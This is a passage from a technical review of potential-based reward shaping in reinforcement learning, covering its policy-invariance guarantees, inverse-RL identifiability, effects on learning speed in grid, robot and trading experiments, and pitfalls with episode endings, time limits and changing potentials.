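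Jenner and colleagues found that this kind of knowledge usually doesn't help. They represent the designer's knowledge as a list of moves that might be possible, with every other move ruled out. The designer of a grid world, for example, may know that the agent can't jump between distant cells, but not where the walls are or how often a move goes astray. They proved that, for γ below 1, bounded potentials still give the only shaping rewards that are safe for every task reward and every environment consistent with the list.

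Their proof requires the list to have *distinguishing actions*. This means that whenever the agent might move from s to either of two states, one action might lead to the first state and a different action might lead to the second. At least one environment consistent with the list then lets the agent choose which of the two states it moves to.

Other shaping rewards can be safe when the agent's actions don't affect whether it receives them. For example, if a card game opens with a single random deal, a bonus for getting an ace in that deal doesn't change any decision, even if no later penalty cancels it. Jenner and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold under a weaker condition than distinguishing actions.

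A designer can check whether a shaping reward F is potential-based by comparing every pair of two-step routes that share a start and an end. If the discounted shaping totals always match, F is potential-based, provided that any two first moves from a state can lead to a common state one step later. The bicycle's bonus fails this check because riding a metre towards the goal and back earns 1, while riding a metre along a circle centred on the goal and back earns nothing.

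### Every safe change in a known problem

Under the converse, a shaping reward that is not potential-based can still be harmless in some tasks. In the line of four states, the plain bonus of 3 is not potential-based, but at γ = 0.99 the best policy is still to go straight to the goal.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full set of safe changes for a given problem with finitely many states and γ below 1. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old reward R₁ exactly when there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

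Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others.

The left-hand side never exceeds Ψ(s), and it equals Ψ(s) for at least one action because every state has an optimal action. Ψ(s) is therefore its maximum over all actions, which makes Ψ the optimal value function of the new problem. The actions that reach this maximum are optimal in the new problem, and by the condition they are the same actions that were optimal in the original.

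The plain bonus in the line of four states shows how the condition works. The goal has Ψ = 0. Going forward is optimal under the original reward, so it must satisfy the condition with equality. That makes Ψ equal to 100 in the fourth state and 2 + 100γ in the third. At γ = 0.99, Ψ in the third state is 101, and stepping back from the fourth state gives −1 + 0.99 × 101 = 98.99. This is below 100, as the condition requires, and the other backward moves also satisfy the condition. At γ = 0.999, Ψ in the third state is 101.9, and stepping back from the fourth state gives 100.80, which exceeds 100 and violates the condition.

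The condition allows far more changes to the reward than potentials do. A designer can pick any values for the states, set the rewards of the optimal actions to match, and make every other action fall short by any amount. The new rewards can therefore greatly exaggerate or understate how bad a mistake is. Potential-based shaping doesn't change how far each action falls short of the optimal one.

The condition is also hard to use for design. It requires knowing the transition probabilities and the optimal actions, and a designer who already knew the optimal actions would not need to train an agent to find them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places potential-based shaping inside this larger set, which depends on both the transition probabilities and the discount factor. The potential-based changes depend only on the discount factor.

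Skalse and colleagues identify one other kind of safe change, *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability and earns 1 either way. Changing the rewards to 101 for A and −99 for B would keep the expected reward at 1 and leave every Q-value the same, but only while A and B remain equally likely.

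### What behaviour can't reveal about a reward

These safe changes complicate *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. If two rewards produce the same behaviour, we can't distinguish them by observing it. The reward is then what statisticians call *partially identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data can only narrow it down to a set of possibilities.

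An observer who sees every optimal action in every state can narrow the reward down only to the set that Skalse and colleagues describe. If the demonstrator might leave out some optimal actions, the observer learns even less. A reward that is zero everywhere, or one that consists only of differences in potential, then fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal.

When a demonstrator makes mistakes, the frequencies of its actions can show an observer how much worse each mistake is, as well as which action is best. Researchers often assume that the demonstrator is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's advantage under the optimal policy and β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. If β is 1 and the demonstrator chooses one of two actions 73% of the time and the other 27%,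 their advantages differ by about 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a known environment and β, this leaves exactly two sources of ambiguity, potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution. Potential-based shaping remains ambiguous because it leaves every advantage unchanged. An observer could watch any number of rides and still not distinguish a cyclist rewarded only for arriving from one who also gains and loses reward, according to the potential-based formula, as the distance to the goal changes.

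Two rewards with the same advantages can differ only by potential-based shaping and redistribution. The proof uses the difference between their value functions as a potential. Shaping the first reward with this potential gives it the same Q-values as the second. The Bellman equation then implies that the shaped reward and the second reward have the same expected value for every action, so any remaining difference is a redistribution.

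Asking people which of two pieces of behaviour is better can remove the ambiguity about potentials. Suppose their errors follow the same Boltzmann pattern, becoming more common when the two pieces are closer in value. If the comparisons include a single move against no move at all, unlimited answers reveal the reward for every possible move. But if people compare only complete, endless runs from the starting states, any potential that is equal in all those states remains undetectable, because it changes every run's total by the same amount.

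Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the learned reward is used. If an agent uses it in the environment where the observer learned it, neither potentials nor redistribution changes the optimal policies, so both are harmless. Potentials are still harmless in a new environment with the same discount factor, because the theorem holds for any transition probabilities.

Redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing its expected reward, does not carry the same guarantee when the transition probabilities change. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability, the true reward is 1 for both, and the observer has learned 101 for A and −99 for B. If A's probability rises to 60% in a new environment, the action's expected reward under the learned values becomes 21, although its true value is still 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever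 an action's transition probabilities differ between the two environments, redistribution can make its expected reward in the new one any number. The result does not apply if the observer knows that the reward depends only on the current state and action, because there is then nothing to redistribute. Otherwise, a reward that explains a robot's behaviour perfectly in a simulator may be badly wrong for the real machine, even if the simulator is only slightly inaccurate.

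## Does potential-based shaping make learning faster?

Potential-based shaping often speeds up learning, but the 1999 theorem doesn't guarantee a speedup, since it covers useless and misleading potentials as well as good ones. For example, if Φ is 0 in every state, the agent learns at the same speed as it would without shaping. Bahrpeyma points out that results on policy invariance show only that shaping is safe, and that theories of when it helps are still partial.

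### The ideal potential

Ng, Harada and Russell suggested choosing a potential Φ close to the optimal value function V*. If Φ equals V*, the shaped problem has an optimal value of V* − Φ = 0 in every state. Klassen notes that this would make learning easy.

In the corridor of eleven cells with γ = 0.9, a step right from cell 8 (value 0.9) to cell 9 (value 1) earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. A step left to cell 7 (value 0.81) earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The step into the goal earns the task reward of 1 minus the potential of cell 9, which is also 1, for a total of 0. Every optimal move earns 0 and any other move earns less, so the agent can judge a move by its immediate reward.

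But a designer rarely knows V*. Laud remarks that knowing V* is almost enough to compute the optimal policy directly, since only the transition probabilities are missing. In practice, the designer has to guess V*, and how much shaping helps depends partly on that guess.

### The experiments of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell tried two such guesses in square grids. In the first task, the agent started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one. At each step it chose one of four directions, and it moved that way 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Each step gave a reward of −1, without discounting, so V* was minus the expected number of steps to the goal.

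Random moves tend to cancel out, so an agent that heads for the goal gets about 0.8 cells closer per step. A reasonable estimate of V* is therefore

Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance to the goal) / 0.8

where the Manhattan distance is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between two cells. They tested this potential and half of it, 0.5Φ₀.

Without shaping, every move earns −1, so the agent learns nothing from a single step about which direction is better. With Φ₀, getting one cell closer to the goal earns −1 + 1.25 = 0.25 and getting one cell further away earns −2.25. Some moves are random, so away from the edges, heading towards the goal earns 0 on average and heading away earns −2. With 0.5Φ₀, these averages become −0.5 and −1.5, so heading towards the goal still earns more, but the gap is half as large.

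The second task added numbered flags, which the agent had to pick up in order before going to the goal. The state now had to include which flags the agent already held. With four flags and the goal, there were five subgoals, and the potential was

Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. If t is fixed at 100, the potential is −90 at the start and rises by 20 with each flag. The 0.5 presumably reflects that an agent between two flags is on average halfway to the next one. This potential contains no information about where the flags are. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate, Φ₁.

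Laud describes the outcome as faster learning, shown by experiment without any analysis of when to expect it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, write that Ng and colleagues considered shaping useful even with a potential far from V*. They also note that the early grids had no walls, so the Manhattan distance was the true length of the shortest path, which made the designer's guess unusually good.

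### Shaping as a head start

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) explained where the benefit comes from by proving that potential-based shaping has the same effect on a Q-learning agent as adding Φ(s) to every initial Q-value for state s without changing the rewards.

Two agents learn in the same corridor as before, with γ = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1, and a potential equal to a tenth of the cell number, except at the goal, where it is 0. The first agent starts with a table of zeros and receives shaping rewards. The second receives only the task reward, but each entry in its table starts at the potential of its cell, so both entries for cell 3 start at 0.3 and both for cell 4 at 0.4.

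Suppose each agent steps right from cell 3 to cell 4. The shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.06, so the first agent's entry becomes

0 + 0.1 × (0.06 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.006

The second agent gets no reward, and its entry becomes

0.3 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.3) = 0.306

Both entries rise by 0.006. If each agent later steps left from cell 3 to cell 2, both entries for that move fall by 0.012:

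| Entry in cell 3 | Shaped agent | Agent that starts at Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Right, after one try | 0.006 | 0.306 |
| Left, after one try | −0.012 | 0.288 |
| Difference | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The general proof is by induction. Suppose the two tables have changed by the same amounts so far and therefore still differ by Φ. On the next step, the first agent's error contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because of the shaping reward. The second agent's error contains the same two terms because its estimate for s′ is higher by Φ(s′) and its estimate for s is higher by Φ(s). The errors are equal, so the tables change by the same amount again.

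The agents also behave alike, as long as they choose actions by comparing the entries within a state. Wiewiora notes that nearly all common rules for choosing actions work this way, including those that occasionally pick an action at random. The result extends to Sarsa and to eligibility traces, which Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle. For an agent with a look-up table, Wiewiora recommends simply filling the table with the potential at the start.

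Potential-based shaping therefore has the benefits of a better first guess, and also the risks of a first guess. If the entries start too low, the agent settles for the first action that looks better than the others and has little reason to try the rest. It may then need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem before it first reaches the goal. If the entries start too high and moves have predictable results, each action the agent tries turns out worse than its entry predicted, so the agent moves on to an untried one, and the number of steps grows only polynomially. Wiewiora warns that a carelessly chosen potential can lead to poor learning for this reason.

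In the 1999 grid, each step gives a reward of −1, so every true value is negative. An unshaped agent with a table of zeros is therefore already optimistic and explores widely. Φ₀ lowers its starting values to about the right level, which removes some of the need to explore. In the corridor, all the true values are positive, so a table of zeros doesn't encourage exploration in this way, and a good potential gives the agent a direction instead.

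### How long until the agent gets useful feedback?

Laud and DeJong proposed measuring how hard a reward makes a problem by its *reward horizon*, the number of decisions an agent must make before it can reliably tell from the rewards it has collected which first decision was best. Backgammon with a reward only for winning has a horizon as long as the game. Laud proved that shaping with Φ = V* gives a horizon of one.

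Laud and DeJong also defined the *critical region*, the states that a nearly optimal policy has a significant chance of visiting. In Laud's example, a tennis player doesn't need to practise returning a smash while facing backwards. Their algorithm tries every policy up to the horizon from one state, fixes the best first action, and moves on to the next state. The number of practice runs it needs grows less than quadratically with the size of the critical region but exponentially with the horizon, and doesn't depend on the total number of states. With four actions and predictable moves, there are 4 action sequences to compare at a horizon of one, 1,024 at five and about a million at ten. Even a modest shortening of the horizon can therefore save many practice runs.

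This bound applies only to their algorithm, so they tested ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that made about 30 decisions per run. They gave the walker a shaping reward after every action, or gave it the average of those rewards after every 5 or 15 actions. The walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 runs with immediate rewards, 2,700 with a delay of 5 actions and 4,500 with a delay of 15. Without shaping, it took 7,000 runs.

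These figures are good evidence that prompt feedback helps, but not that potential-based shaping does. According to Laud's thesis, the walker's shaping reward was a penalty for departing from a chosen amount of rocking and leg swing, which is not potential-based. The thesis also reports that with badly chosen amounts, the walker soon stopped improving at about 3 or 7 metres, while an unshaped walker eventually reached about 12.

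The better evidence on potentials comes from Laud's larger version of the 1999 grid, with 100 cells on each side. Laud divided the grid into diagonal bands and used a potential that was constant within each band and jumped at the edge, so the width of the bands set the horizon. Q-learning took about 800,000 moves to learn a good route at a horizon of 12 and about 3.5 million at a horizon of 34. At the maximum horizon of 198, it learned barely faster than without shaping.

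Laud also tested Φ = V*, using a starting table with random errors of up to 75 in either direction. After two million moves, the shaped agent's routes were within a few hundred steps of the optimum. The unshaped agent needed about nineteen million moves to get its routes below 5,000 steps.

Rougher knowledge also sped up learning. In one test, Laud gave a high potential only to scattered subgoals along two walls of the grid, with invented values that rose towards the goal. The agent still learned faster than without shaping, but the benefit shrank as the subgoals got further apart. At one spacing, its performance fell slightly late in training, and Laud suspects that subgoals on the left wall were drawing it the wrong way. In another test, the agent learned its own potential from the advice that moving up or right is good, which worked better than most of the hand-placed subgoals.

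Gupta and colleagues later proved, in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022), that shaping can also help a learner that uses exploration bonuses. They used shaping to adjust those bonuses and showed that the agent could then ignore large parts of the state space. The size of the saving depended on the quality of the shaping. Like Laud and DeJong's, their proof covers an algorithm they modified for the purpose.

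### When a perfect potential fails

Müller and Kudenko found that even Φ = V* can be useless if the initial Q-values are poorly chosen. They trained Q-learning agents on a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal. When all Q-values started at 1, or all at −1, the agent had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, the agent learned quickly but took a while to settle. A slightly pessimistic starting value of −0.01 removed that delay.

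The first update explains the difference. Before any learning, every entry has the same value Q₀, so the update moves an entry towards R′ + γQ₀, where R′ is the shaped reward. The entry rises only if

R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

and an entry that rises makes the agent repeat the action. Suppose γ is 0.95 and Q₀ is −1. Any action that earns more than −0.05 then looks good. With Φ = V*, an agent more than about 14 steps from the goal loses less than that by stepping in the wrong direction, so it may latch on to whichever action it happens to try first. If Q₀ is 1, the agent needs more than 0.05 to be encouraged, and even the optimal action earns only 0. It then has to try everything, often several times.

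Their remedy is to add a constant c to every potential except those of the end states. This changes the shaping reward by (γ − 1)c on each step that doesn't reach an end state, so the designer can choose c to offset the starting values and any fixed reward per step. If the starting values Q₀ are −1 and there is no reward per step, c is 1. This agrees with Wiewiora's result, since adding 1 to the potential has the same effect as starting the table at 0.

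On a grid with a reward at the goal, only agents with the matching constant learned the optimal route within 250,000 steps. On the same grid with a penalty of 1 per step, some agents with the matching constant learned very quickly and others did not learn at all. The potentials were now strongly negative, and Müller and Kudenko gave every final state a potential of 0, including the one where an agent ran out of time. Some agents therefore learned to collect a large reward by returning to the place where an earlier run had timed out.

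They also tested deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network. In the cart-and-pole task, a potential that favored keeping the pole upright helped when the constant shift in reward was zero or negative, and ruined learning when the shift was positive. In Mountain Car, a car must build up speed by rocking between two hills, and each step carries a penalty of 1. With speed as the potential, only agents with a shift of 0 or 1 solved the task reliably. The shift of 1, which cancels the penalty, worked best.

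Adding a constant to the potential can't solve every problem of this kind. Where the potential changes only slightly from step to step, discounting can give the shaping reward the wrong sign. The bicycle is an extreme case. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal in metres, γ is 0.99 and each step lasts a hundredth of a second, in which the bicycle moves 2.8 centimetres. At 1,000 metres from the goal, a step straight towards it earns a shaping reward of 10.03, and a step straight away from it earns 9.97. The optimal policy is still to ride to the goal, but an agent whose value table starts at zero would at first raise its estimates for both directions well above zero. Adding 1,000 to the potential fixes this at the start, where the two steps now earn about 0.03 and −0.03. But halfway to the goal, both would earn about −5.

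The potential can affect learning speed in another way when the learner uses a neural network. *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 theoretical paper, studies agents that estimate values as a weighted sum of features of the state. These agents learn quickly about features that vary a lot and slowly about the others, so a potential helps if it shifts what remains to be learned towards the features that vary most.

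### Walking and grasping robots

Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested potentials on a much harder task in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023). They trained a simulated version of MIT's humanoid robot to run at a commanded speed by controlling ten leg joints. The basic reward covered speed, smoothness and effort. They added three hints, for an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and straight, symmetrical legs. One group of robots received each hint as a direct reward at every step, and another received it as a potential, so that only improvements earned a reward.

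With ten training runs per group, the potentials made learning only marginally faster, and the final scores on the basic reward were slightly higher. The more useful gain was consistency, as the variance between runs was 0.95 with potentials, 1.9 with direct rewards and 2.0 without hints. Jeon and colleagues also varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its normal value. Heavily weighted direct rewards made the robots neglect running to satisfy the hint, especially the hint to stay upright, because a running body sways. The potentials were far less sensitive to the weights. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), a review, accordingly lists potential-based rewards as a way to make reward terms easier to design.

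Robots without hints often ran with their legs turned inward, and both kinds of hint corrected this. In theory a potential can't change the best gait, so the robots without hints had probably settled on a gait that was good enough early on and never found a better one. Like Lagoudakis and Parr, Jeon and colleagues departed from the formula by leaving the discount out of the shaping term, because learning was otherwise unstable. This might help because, in the bicycle calculation without the discount, a step towards the goal earns 0.028 and a step away earns −0.028 at any distance.

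Later robot results are mixed. *SLOPE* (2026) describes two manipulation tasks, inserting a peg and moving an object, in which potentials alone substantially improved an existing learner called MoDem. In *MAPL* (2026), potential differences helped the paper's own method for learning to walk, but often caused two competing methods to stop improving early or become unstable. *MAPL* attributes these problems to the poor quality of the competing methods' underlying rewards, which came from language models or simpler preference models. This explanation is plausible, since a potential can't repair a bad task reward, but it comes from the developers of the rival method.

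### Walls, lava and a stockbroker

Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran the most careful comparison of potentials so far, with 160 training runs and an analysis plan registered in advance. Each agent saw only a small square of a 9-by-9 grid and had to find the single gap in a wall or in a strip of lava. Stepping into the lava ended the episode. They compared no shaping with two potentials, one based on straight-line distance to the goal and one on the length of the shortest path around obstacles. The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that adjusts a policy network using value estimates from a second network, the *critic*.

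The table gives the final success rates, averaged over ten runs each, with the number of runs that never learned the task in brackets:

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7-by-7 view | 76% (1) | 61% (3) | 93% (0) |
| Lava, 5-by-5 view | 71% (2) | 71% (1) | 89% (0) |
| Wall, 7-by-7 view | 100% (0) | 97% (0) | 98% (0) |
| Wall, 5-by-5 view | 96% (0) | 93% (0) | 68% (3) |

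In the lava task, the shortest-path potential also sped up learning with both views, though with the larger view the advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant. Unshaped agents mostly failed because they couldn't find the gap, and this potential led them through it. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit, since it also rewards an agent for walking up to the lava where there is no gap. In the wall task, unshaped agents already did well, so shaping could improve little. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential measurably slowed learning.

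Shaping also made agents more likely to end in the lava early in training. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of unshaped runs ended there, compared with 28.9% for the shortest-path potential and 53.3% for the straight-line potential. The potentials were negative everywhere except at the end states, where they had to be 0. Stepping into the lava halfway to the goal therefore earned an immediate shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole run, the shaping rewards added up to the same discounted total however the run ended, so dying was never the best policy, but an untrained agent had to learn this.

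The three failed runs in the wall task got stuck in loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive reward that discounting adds to every step when potentials are negative. They added a constant to the potential, much as Müller and Kudenko recommend, which turned this reward into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still failed to learn, and the cause remains unknown.

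*RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents safe while they learn, reports a similar failure. In a grid world with bombs, an automatically generated potential made one learner slightly unstable and left it with a worse policy. A second learner collapsed to the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward.

A trading problem provides the hardest test, because the ideal potential, V*, could be calculated from an existing mathematical solution. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained PPO agents to act as a broker who must trade away the risk from clients' orders. Using V* as the potential brought no reliable improvement across five training runs. The policy networks were large enough, since they could learn the correct trades when trained on them directly, but the critics could not reliably rank similar trades.

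The equivalence with starting values offers a partial explanation. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that a critic that has correctly learned the shaped values cancels the shaping reward exactly, so the policy network receives the same signal as it would without shaping. A potential can then help only by making the values easier for the critic to learn. With Φ = V*, the correct values are 0 everywhere, which should be easy to learn, but the broker's shaped rewards still vary with chance movements in the market. This noise may have hidden the small differences between similar trades.

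## Where does the guarantee stop?

The right policy was still optimal in the wall and stockbroker tasks, so the learners' failures there don't contradict the 1999 theorem. But the theorem has conditions, and designers routinely break several of them, for example by stopping runs after a fixed time or revising their potentials during training. The optimal policy can then change.

### Two endings

Potentials cancel because the agent loses each state's potential when it leaves that state. It never leaves the last state of an episode, so it keeps that state's potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows with a small example how this can reverse the best choice. An agent in a state with potential 0 has two actions, and each leads to a different ending:

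| | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 100 |
| Potential | 1,000 | 10 |
| Shaping reward | 1,000γ | 10γ |
| Total | 1,000γ | 100 + 10γ |

The agent should choose the second ending, but the first has the higher total whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the first ending totals 990 and the second 109.9. A smaller γ would not make shaping safe in general, because for any fixed γ above 0, some other choice of potentials gives the wrong ending the higher total.

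This could not happen in a problem that never ends. An agent that stayed in the first ending forever would keep receiving the shaping reward γΦ − Φ, which is −10 per step at γ = 0.99. These rewards have a discounted total of −1,000, which exactly cancels the potential. If the episode stops at the first ending, the agent never receives them, so the potential is not cancelled.

Grześ proposes counting a state's potential as 0 whenever an episode ends there. Both shaping rewards in the example are then 0, and the agent takes the 100. If the potential has risen during the episode, the shaping reward on the last move cancels everything the agent has gained from that rise.

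Two weaker rules had seemed sufficient. Ng, Harada and Russell left the shaping reward undefined for moves out of a goal state, which doesn't restrict the potential an agent receives on the way in. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward for the final move. But suppose an extra state comes before each ending, and these two states have potentials of 1,000 and 10. The agent gains 1,000γ or 10γ when it enters one of these states and never loses it. The totals are 1,000γ and 110γ, so the agent now makes the wrong choice at every discount factor above 0.

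Terminal states can safely have a nonzero potential if they all share the same value and rewards are not discounted, as in the repaired line of four states. With discounting, a shared positive potential favours episodes that end early.

### Running out of time

Most training runs have a step limit, so almost any state can be the last. In the same corridor of eleven cells, let γ be 0.9, the limit be 20 steps, and the potential equal the cell number except at the goal, where it is 0. An agent that walks straight to the goal earns 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, for reaching it, and its shaping rewards cancel. An agent that walks to cell 8 and then paces between cells 8 and 9 is in cell 8 when time runs out. Its shaping rewards add up to 8 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.97, so it earns more than the agent that reaches the goal.

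The remedy is again to give cell 8 potential 0 in runs that stop there and its usual potential in all other runs. This restores the optimal policy but can disrupt learning when the agent's input doesn't include the time left. Müller and Kudenko's agents, for example, returned to places where earlier runs had timed out.

In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) studied how much harm a step limit does if the designer doesn't correct for it. They proved that in tasks where the agent only has to reach a goal, shaping preserves the ordering of all policies that get there within the limit. The proof doesn't cover the loitering agent, which never reaches the goal. On a grid of eight rooms, their shaped Q-learning agent did better than an earlier method that avoids the bias by training two agents at once, which takes twice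 the computation.

For other tasks they proved that the optimal policy survives if the limit H is long enough. When potentials lie between 0 and Φmax and rewards between 0 and Rmax, the condition is

H > log_γ [ gap / (Φmax + Rmax / (1 − γ)) ]

where the gap is the difference in value between the best policy and the second best. With γ = 0.99, potentials up to 10, rewards up to 1 and a gap of 1, the limit has to be at least 468 steps. A gap of 0.01 raises this to 926. A designer seldom knows the gap, so the formula is more useful for showing that long limits are safer than for choosing one.

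Grześ also found a use for the leftover potential in R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of its environment and plans with it. R-max treats anything it has not tried often enough as leading to the highest possible value, which draws it towards unexplored states. Its plans end when they reach an unexplored state. If these states all have potential 0, the shaping rewards cancel and R-max explores exactly as it would have without them, however good the potential is elsewhere. The designer therefore has to leave some potential uncancelled to steer exploration. Grześ proved that R-max stays optimistic if unexplored states have potentials of 0 or more and the task's known end states have potential 0.

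### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 theorem gives each state one fixed potential. A designer may want to revise the potentials as training goes on, for instance because a program is estimating them from the agent's own experience. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time the agent arrived in s and t′ the time it arrived in s′. The agent must lose, on leaving a state, the same potential it received on entering.

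Suppose there is no discounting and a state's potential drops from 5 to 2 while the agent is in it. The agent received 5 on arrival. If the program uses the current potential when the agent leaves, it deducts only 2, so the agent keeps 3. If this happened on every visit, the agent would have a positive reward cycle. The 2012 formula deducts the full 5. The proof is again the telescoping sum.

Devlin and Kudenko tested potentials that never converged. Their agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. One group of agents received a new random potential between 0 and 50 for every state they entered. For another group, the random potential lay between 0 and the distance to the goal, which tended to reward moving away from it. Over 100 repetitions of the experiment, both groups learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than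 agents without shaping. This result counts against Laud's earlier argument that a potential has to converge before the agent can.

Shaping with a potential that changes during training is no longer equivalent to starting with a better table, because a table filled in before training can't account for later changes. For a single agent that eventually finds the optimal policy, the difference affects only how it explores.

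*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the 2012 proof to keep improving its potential throughout training, and sets the potential of every end state to 0. The proof does not cover other kinds of changing bonus, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that reward functions written by language models have no such guarantee. Giving a bonus only once per episode prevents an agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change the best policy. For example, an agent will take a detour to collect a single bonus of 5 if the detour reduces its other rewards by less than 5.

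Many modern learners keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past moves on which they train again later. If the potential has changed in the meantime, two stored moves into the same state may carry different shaping rewards, and one action can look better than another just because the agent tried it at a different time. Programs that rescale rewards during training may also add a potential at one scale and subtract it at another. Bahrpeyma treats replay buffers and reward normalisation as cases where designers have to check the guarantee separately. Researchers still don't know how fast a potential can change before the learner becomes unstable.

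### Advice about actions

A potential for states can't express "turn left here" directly. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore gave potentials to pairs of states and actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe two versions, *look-ahead advice* and *look-back advice*, and note that the theory covers the first. Its shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The sum still telescopes, but what remains now depends on the first action:

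Q′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

Shaping with a state potential lowers all the Q-values in a state equally, but look-ahead advice lowers the recommended action's Q-value the most. Suppose left is worth 5 and right is worth 4, and the designer correctly advises left by giving it a potential of 3 and right a potential of 0. The shaped values are then 2 and 4, so an agent that took the action with the larger value would go right.

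The agent therefore has to add the advice back and choose the action with the largest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which gives 5 and 4 again. The advice helps because, under this rule, a new agent with a table of zeros takes the recommended action. Its experience then gradually corrects any bad advice.

Look-ahead advice can still lose information. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second, where the agent takes it again, the undiscounted shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so the expert's advice adds nothing to the reward for the first move.

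### Can any bonus become a potential?

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to let designers write an ordinary bonus and have a program find the potentials. Their method trains the agent's usual table of Q-values and, at the same time, a second value function, Φ. Φ learns from the negative of the bonus B, so it estimates the negative of the total bonus the agent will collect from each state and action. At every step the program uses the latest Φ as the potential for look-ahead advice.

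Once Φ has settled for a given policy, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −B(s, a) + γ × (average of Φ(s′, a′))

so γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals B(s, a) on average. For example, if the agent earns a bonus of 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, Φ is −100 everywhere and the shaping reward is −99 + 100 = 1. The agent receives the designer's bonus, but as a difference in potential.

Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the optimal policy was also safe. According to their derivation, the agent had to add back only the initial advice, Φ₀. If Φ started at 0, the agent could choose actions by its shaped Q-values alone.

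In the grid world where the plain bonus had made agents loop, the converted bonus sped up learning. In the cart-and-pole task, the method balanced the pole reliably after about 30 episodes and outperformed the alternatives it was compared with.

There was reason for suspicion, though, because if the shaping reward equals the plain bonus on average, an agent that maximises the total should learn the same behaviour as it would from the plain bonus. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified the error. Φ₀ is the right correction only for the agent's first decision. At a later time t, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), so the agent has to add back the current advice, Φₜ. The 2012 result avoids this problem because its potentials are the same for every action in a state.

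Behboudian and colleagues built a test with deliberately bad advice. In a grid of two cells by two, reaching the goal earned 1, and an "expert" paid 1 for every move away from the goal. The discount factor was 0.3. Consider an agent next to the goal that can either step in or step away, come back and then step in:

| | Step into the goal | Step away first |
|---|---|---|
| Value under the task reward | 1 | 0.09 |
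| Settled advice, Φₜ | 0 | −1 |
| Shaped value | 1 | 1.09 |
| Shaped value + Φₜ | 1 | 0.09 |

Φ₀ is 0, so adding it leaves the agent with the third row, and the agent steps away. In the experiments, agents using the original method did not learn the shortest route, even with more exploration. Agents that added Φₜ did learn it. The 2015 experiments could not have shown this problem, because their advice favoured good behaviour.

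The corrected method has a different weakness. With good advice on the same grid, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Φ becomes more negative as it is trained on the bonuses, but the agent's Q-values still include shaping rewards from earlier versions of Φ, which were closer to zero. If the old shaping rewards raised a recommended action's Q-value by 0.5 and Φ is now −0.8, adding Φ leaves that action 0.3 below an otherwise equal action that nobody recommended.

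Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward only and learns Φ separately, as before. It then chooses the action with the largest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0. Since Φ is negative for recommended actions, subtracting it favours them. Once ξ reaches 0, the advice has no influence and the agent is an ordinary learner.

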